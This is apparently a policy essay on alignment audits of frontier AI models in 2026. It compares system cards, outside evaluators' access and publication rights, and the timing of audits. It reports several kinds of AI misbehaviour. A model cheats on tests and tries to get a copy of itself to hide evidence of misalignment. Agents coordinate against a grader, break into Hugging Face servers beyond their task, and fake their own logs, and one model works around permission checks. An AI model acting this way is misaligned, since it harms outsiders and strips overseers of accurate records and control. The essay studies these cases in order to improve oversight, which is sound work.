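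The main complaint of cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behavior changes when it believes it is being tested. The writer also finds the card's wording too confusing to tell how often the model believes this. Both criticisms seem reasonable, especially since Anthropic already has the transcripts. Anthropic could answer much of this by reporting how the model behaves when it does and doesn't believe it is in a test.

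The card also weakens one of the arguments for the low risk rating. In a passage quoted in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 is better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when overseers can't see its reasoning. The company still believes that the model's low absolute performance on new tests of covert action supports the rating. That may be true of Mythos 5.2, but if concealment keeps improving, Anthropic will eventually have to base a low rating on other evidence.

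Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low but objects to how Anthropic reaches such ratings. He says the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a more capable model has crossed a new threshold, though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. This method would still make a poor legal standard, because a developer can't know in advance what result would fail and a regulator can't show that one did.

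### When a result has stopped something

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in halting work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI says it paused some frontier training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds. It held back its large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the announcement came days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue.

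The pause followed an incident rather than an audit result. But OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before its own staff use it, according to the safety overview it published with Astra. The evaluation works like a release requirement, but on a smaller scale and at an earlier stage. It protects against damage inside the company as well as outside it, though OpenAI sets the condition and decides whether the model has met it.

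The clearest case of a test result stopping a release came a few weeks later. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's claims that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was its most aligned and was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. A newer version can therefore fail where the older one did well, which is a good argument for auditing updates as well as entirely new models.

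The decision is good evidence that an internal alignment test can stop a commercially important release without a law requiring it, but weaker evidence that such tests do so consistently. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, in what kinds of tasks, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. The same figures for models that OpenAI did release would show whether the company applied the same limit to them. A company may also find it easier to stop a release soon after a public incident, when another failure would be especially damaging.

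OpenAI proposed a more general rule in September 2026, under which a frontier training run would continue only with a safety case. If an audit was inconclusive, the developer would have to stop training. The rule would add little if the developer could approve its own safety case. Requiring approval from an independent reviewer would be much stricter than anything in the system cards, but it would also create a bottleneck in the middle of training.

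### Whether this is an industry practice

Anthropic and OpenAI both audit alignment before release and publish much of what they find, but two companies are too few to establish that such audits are an industry practice. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, xAI said that it had not commissioned any independent tests of dangerous capabilities or tendencies before releasing the model in question. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said that it intended to share its model with independent organisations, but preferred not to name them. These answers show that developers with similar products had very different habits when nothing required them to do the same thing. The answers are more than a year old and concern outside testing, so they don't show what either company now does with its own staff.

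System cards are established enough that researchers compare them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review of how transparent and verifiable the cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. But each company chooses its own scenarios, scores and thresholds, so a bank can't use the cards to decide whether Mythos 5.2 or Astra is more likely to delete the bank's files.

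Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to a common test in 2025, when each ran its own alignment evaluations on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer a large share of factual questions, which reduced their errors but also made them less useful. A competitor has the skill to run a demanding audit and little reason to flatter the model, but it may hesitate to publish harsh findings if the other company is about to audit its models. The exercise couldn't have stopped a release because customers were already using all the models.

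### What an internal auditor could add

A self-reported audit shows only what the company tested and chose to report. System cards contain enough embarrassing findings that calling them advertising would be unfair, but a company that admits some faults may not have reported all of them. Readers can't tell how many tests the company ran but left out, or whether it changed a threshold after seeing the result. Outside testers only partly solve this problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had the final say over what its system cards include from outside assessors' reports.

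Developers already have some internal checks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic reviewed that model before release. One team evaluated specific capabilities, another criticised its work, and the result went to the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy and then to the chief executive, who made the final decision. Mowshowitz agreed with the release, but wrote in the second part of his review that the process was breaking down and wasn't on course to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Even good reviewers in this arrangement answer to someone who also wants to sell the model.

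The internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues propose would give them another route, through the board. A chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan for the board to approve. The auditors would have access to internal information that few outsiders see, although any outside specialists among them might see the most sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time. At Calder, such an auditor could compare the published 4% failure rate with the full log of test runs, check that the team hadn't discarded the longest jobs, and ask who had approved the launch, without needing to question Heron again from scratch.

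Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, the systems around it and the governance around it, and recommend planning all three together. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, interfere most with releases and go out of date quickly as models and attack methods change. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer because lines of authority change slowly. Planning the audits together is sensible because a company could follow every internal rule and still release a misaligned model if its alignment tests were poor.

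The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires the companies that sign it to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk management, though it doesn't specify who does the checking. Few people have the necessary expertise, and Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to preserve real independence in fast-moving companies that their founders still lead. A board that rarely overrules its chief executive is unlikely to do so because of an auditor's report. Normally only the board receives that report, so customers and regulators would still depend on the company to tell them what the auditor found.

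## What outside assessors have been allowed to see, do and publish

Outside assessors can tell customers and regulators what a board might not disclose, but only if the developer lets them see the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models since GPT-4, usually by letting an outside team use its own methods to test one capability of an early checkpoint. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to bring assessors inside the company. These assessors can see more, but the companies still control much of the arrangement.

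### A test that the model spoiled

In June 2026, METR reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. (Apollo tested Sol separately for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page listing its work.)

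METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

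The estimate then depended on how METR counted the cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting cheating as failure gives a 30% success rate, so the model's horizon is probably below 20 hours. Counting it as success gives 70%, so the horizon is probably longer. Excluding the four tasks it cheated on gives 50%, but from only six tasks. METR's real estimates for Sol varied far more between these methods.

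| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but it relied partly on the developer's own figures, which an outside test is supposed to check.

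METR mainly tested capabilities, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models. It also learned something about alignment from the cheating and from incidents that OpenAI shared, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that such faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. It said it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to evade detection.

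METR's two points are compatible. Visible faults show that the model misbehaves, but also that the monitoring can detect it, and a clean record is reassuring only if the monitoring still works. Even then, catching faults that a model barely hides is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch those it hides well. Astra soon came close to the case METR described, with about half as many serious flags as Sol and less revealing reasoning. METR says the usual testing before release can't establish whether a model has improved or become better at evasion, because that requires deep access to the company's systems.

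OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

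### Four companies at once

The companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about those models' capabilities, how they used and monitored AI, and how fast their technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

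METR investigated whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. An alignment audit mainly provides evidence about motive. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

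This assessment covered companies over a set period rather than individual models before release. It could therefore include models that a company never sells, but companies could also release models without waiting for it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

METR acknowledges several weaknesses in the process, including that a company could withdraw without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose assessors examine 20 companies and find serious faults at five, and four of those five withdraw. Readers would see 16 reports, one of which describes a serious fault, so the rate would appear to be about 6% instead of 25%. Nothing suggests that a company withdrew from METR's pilot, but under these terms outsiders might never find out if one had.

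Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed that they had done so only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right as long as participation is voluntary. A legal requirement would make the company need an evaluation, but if it could choose among several evaluators, each would still have a reason to please it.

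### Checking the developer's argument

An outsider can also review the developer's own case for safety without testing the model again. METR did this with Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. The evidence METR lists includes the results of Anthropic's alignment audit, its trials with model organisms, and the models' observed behaviour after release. Such a reviewer could tell Calder that ten short jobs are too few to show that Heron is honest, but couldn't find a fault that none of Calder's tests had provoked.

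Such reviews can contradict the developer. METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR hadn't reviewed whether the company was right to leave it out of the public report.

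METR's next review was part of a much deeper investigation that lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys. The team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

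METR used this evidence to check Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration in research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

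METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. This estimate concerns the pace of research rather than alignment, but it gives some idea of what internal access adds. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

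The estimate is still uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Readers can do little to narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material.

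Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the finding that a model deletes failing tests, even if the training data that explains the habit might be commercially sensitive. A regulator with access to the full evidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing that evidence to competitors.

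The review didn't bind Anthropic to any action. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its position under that policy. An outside assessor had therefore put pressure on the company to explain itself, but Anthropic still decided whether it had crossed the threshold.

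### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a separate programme for embedded evaluators. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

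METR's employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. There are good reasons to protect all of these, but in an alignment audit, the lack of customer data will make it harder to build realistic tests, and not knowing the architecture may make it harder to judge what the chain of thought leaves out.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. METR holds the third and highest tier of access and has similar publication rights. Anthropic can't veto METR's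 findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR can question a redaction publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

These rights followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. To explain a risk, an assessor may need the information a company most wants to protect. Anthropic had recently become more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that assessors disclose any redactions and limits on their access.

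Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The working arrangements are similar, but METR is there at the company's invitation and has none of a regulator's powers. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, that would include assessing whether models behave as intended. That could make alignment audits less dependent on one small nonprofit, although Anthropic says its partnerships with assessors other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

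### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The company says the assessors' access can include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

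Apollo's assignment is particularly close to an alignment audit. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, which it calls subversion. Apollo will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training didn't give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming don't elicit it.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
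- If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. A model that can reason about subversion without being detected could pass the tests and leave few signs of misconduct in internal use. Because Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's, the fourth claim may be the hardest to establish for OpenAI's newer models.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. The reports will include its methods and any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

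The rules on speaking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses the employees whom Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

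Suppose Calder had the same rules, and an engineer told an assessor that managers had ignored an early warning about Heron's deleted tests. If the assessor couldn't find the warning in the company's records, it would have to ask Calder to confirm the story. Calder could refuse, and the public might learn about the refusal but not the warning. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it may also discourage employees from speaking, since the company could work out who had talked.

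METR's planned alignment assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including faults that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at training and test tasks, and monitoring records. This could catch a fault during training, before the model reaches customers. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October.

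METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring systems during an assessment that ended in August, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the assessors agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, which gave them less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment of the systems.

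Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps and possible improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will analyse models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work could make a model safer, but it is a poor substitute for an assessment meant to inform the public.

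### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators and give them access similar to employees'. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November agreements were much narrower. Only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors are missing.

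Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can often approve both the members of an assessment team and the staff they meet. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) METR said in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four assessors credible, but says OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and Mowshowitz notes that it didn't mention the promise.

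OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

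The critics are right about the pledge, because an ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission for every useful conversation with a colleague. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable case for starting with a pilot but doesn't show that the pilot provides employee-like access. Apollo can still investigate training incentives largely through checkpoints and training data. Restricted interviews and the lack of Slack access are a greater problem for finding out whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because that depends more on what employees have noticed.

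### The terms compared

The arrangements differ in ways that the phrase "independent assessment" doesn't convey.

| | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Model and raw chain of thought | Internal models, raw chain of thought and company information | Similar to internal risk teams, with three main exclusions | Selected models, data, systems and staff |
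| **Time** | Not stated | One-month assessment window | Announced in October 2026; end date unclear | Four months |
| **Choice of assessor** | OpenAI agreed to METR | Companies volunteered for METR's pilot | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| **Payment** | None, but METR receives access and computing credits | Same | Same general METR policy | Unclear |
| **Right to publish** | OpenAI had to approve the post | No company veto, but companies controlled non-public facts | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require defined redactions | Two reports, with redactions and limits on interview material |
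| **Effect on release** | No power to stop it | Not tied to releases | No veto announced | No veto announced |

Anthropic's programme gives METR more freedom to follow unexpected leads and publish what it finds. Apollo's assignment is narrower, but its four claims make it easier for readers to check whether the assessors did what they set out to do. A good audit rule could combine a fixed set of questions with enough freedom to investigate problems nobody anticipated.

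Even without payment, METR depends on developers for access and has an interest in being invited back for the next assessment. The right to publish an unfavourable conclusion without the developer's approval therefore still matters.

Time also limits what these programmes can do before a release. OpenAI could launch another model before Apollo's four months are over, unless it chooses to wait. Neither embedded programme seems to have published an alignment assessment by 4 December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether deeper access helps assessors find faults that developers missed. METR's report on Anthropic's research speed came from an earlier, separate arrangement.

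### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta both gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for the Frontier Risk Report. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so the report is a poor basis for judging which had better-behaved models or stronger safeguards.

xAI wasn't among the four participants, though METR names it among the companies that have provided access and computing credits for evaluations, research and engineering. That is more cooperation than xAI's 2025 survey answers suggested, but it says little about how deeply METR could investigate or what it could publish. All three companies have also signed the White House Accord, under which they agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News.

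## The incidents of 2026 and whether release is the right moment to audit

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 happened during a test, and most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. A requirement to audit models just before release would not have covered that model.

### How a test became an attack

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the most its models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many of those may be impossible.

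Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the grader would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face partly to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

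Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". One hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Auditors who question one copy of a model at a time could easily miss a fault that depends on this kind of encouragement from other agents.

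OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents then overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it, which wiped the board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Another audit might not have helped much unless somebody had a duty to act on its findings.

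OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. But the agents reasoned so openly that a monitor would probably have flagged something.

### What six days on site could establish

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and the extra time made a large difference. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had blocked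 access to it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Sol had taken part in the attack. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt later wrote that Sol's outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

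The agents had also faked part of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The fakes that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but subtler ones could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings unless the transcripts they received differ from those logs. In any case, an auditor needs a record that the model under audit can't edit.

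The investigation's agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. An alignment audit would normally try to answer all three questions. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why the model was inclined to do it.

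OpenAI found in its own analysis that probing of off-limits systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded both behaviours. OpenAI discovered these trends only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

### Which stage each case belongs to

Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents. The models in the first three were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also had incidents in tests. In the case of the Australian Medicare portal, ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website but doesn't report whether the model was in training, being tested or already available to customers.

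The table adds two less prominent cases from earlier stages.

| Stage | Cases | What an audit of the final version before release could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In May, an OpenAI agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file | Nothing, because it would have come too late |
| Testing | The Hugging Face attack; the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases | Only actions by models that had already been audited and released |
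| Internal use | Mythos 5.1 working around safety and permission checks at Anthropic | Nothing, because staff were already using the model |
| After release | None confirmed | Faults that reach customers |
| Unclear | The Australian Medicare portal | Possibly the whole incident, if a released model was responsible |

The table has seven cases if each company's test incidents count as one. It isn't clear that an audit of the final version before release would have prevented any of them. It could have prevented three (Meta, Google and the Medicare portal) and part of two more, on the generous assumptions that those models were already on sale when the incidents happened, that the audit would have found the fault, and that the developer would have repaired it.

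The Hugging Face attack is one of the two partial cases. About 5% of the 700 agents ran on Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the rest ran on the internal model. If an audit had kept Sol out of the attack, about 665 agents would still have taken part. METR's test in June had already found that Sol cheated, a closely related fault, but Sol still took part in the attack.

An audit of the product that customers use might also have missed the danger. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Suppose a model tries this in 30% of runs without them and 0.3% with them. An auditor who gives the product 100 tasks has only a 26% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. If the company also runs the model without those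 instructions and software, somebody has to test that version too.

Required audits could cause incidents. ITPro attributes the misconfigurations behind the Meta and Anthropic cases, and behind an OpenAI case, to Irregular, an AI testing firm. If a law requires more tests of dangerous models, often by outsiders under time pressure, it also has to set standards for containing those tests.

### What a list of incidents can't show

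These cases have no comparison group. Nobody knows how often similar models went through similar tests without an incident, or how many faults pre-release audits removed before they could harm anyone. If pre-release audits worked perfectly, all remaining incidents would come from training, testing and internal use, and the list would look much like this one.

Disclosure is also uneven. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes from company publications, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The gap probably has more to do with how much each company publishes than with how its models behave. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

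Uneven reporting can also distort the comparison between stages. Companies keep detailed records of their tests, while a customer whose agent deletes a file may never learn why it disappeared. Suppose 20 incidents happen in tests and companies disclose half of them, while 100 happen after release and customers report 5%. The public list would then have 10 incidents from tests and 5 from released models, so tests would appear to account for two thirds of incidents when they account for a sixth.

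The incidents show that serious harm to outsiders can happen before release, but not that it happens more often than harm after release.

### Why release may be too late

METR made the argument well before these events, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. An agent that a company uses internally could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters. Some of these risks could arise even during training. METR compares AI development to research on dangerous pathogens, where safety duties begin long before anyone has a product to sell.

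Tying the audit to release also schedules it at the worst time. Just before a launch, staff are busy, managers want a date, and everyone has a reason to get through the legal requirements as fast as possible. Apollo, for example, had only three days with Astra. A legal duty might guarantee more time, but it would also make the audit the last obstacle to revenue, which would put more pressure on the auditor.

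A release rule also gives companies a reason to keep their best models to themselves. Calder could reserve a powerful version of Heron for its own engineers and sell a smaller model trained on that version's answers. The audit would then cover only the smaller model, while the riskier one worked on Calder's systems for months and outsiders knew little about it. Calder could also try to avoid an audit by calling a launch to thousands of customers a "research preview", or by presenting a new model as an update to an old one.

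OpenAI's first statement called the main OpenAI model a pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI described it as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Both descriptions may be honest, but a rule that covers only models awaiting release would apply under the first and not the second. The investigators' scope also did not cover whether the prototype would have helped train later products, for example by generating data for them.

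### What release has in its favour

A regulator can see when a model is released, because it appears on a website and customers start paying for it, so the date is hard to dispute. Blocking the release is also a simple penalty, because a company that can't sell a model loses money immediately. But a company might start using a new checkpoint internally at any time, and an inspector would have to learn of it from the company or an employee.

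Release is also when the number of people exposed rises most sharply. If Calder has 500 engineers and sells Heron to 50,000 programmers who use it equally often, a fault that destroys one file in a thousand jobs will destroy 100 times as many of the customers' files as of Calder's own. Calder's engineers also know the model and agreed to work with it. If Calder publishes the weights, it can't take them back.

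An earlier audit can't replace one at release, because training continues and the final version may have faults that earlier ones lacked. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests run when the model was close to launch. Release is a sensible deadline for finding faults like Heron's deleted tests, which mainly hurt customers, but it is too late to find out that a model can break out of its developer's systems.

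### Other moments for an audit

Each alternative moves the audit closer to some of the danger but makes the trigger harder for outsiders to see.

| Trigger | What would set it off | Who would know | Would it have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Offering the model to customers | Everyone | No |
| Before a large training run | Planned computing power above a threshold | The developer, and perhaps its computing supplier | Only if the threshold was no higher than Sol's scale |
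| Before internal deployment | First use on company systems | The developer and its staff | Only if testing counts as use |
| Fixed calendar | A date | Everyone knows the date, but only the developer knows which models exist | Probably, if research models count |
| After an incident | Harm above a set severity | The victim, the developer or nobody | Yes, but only after the attack |

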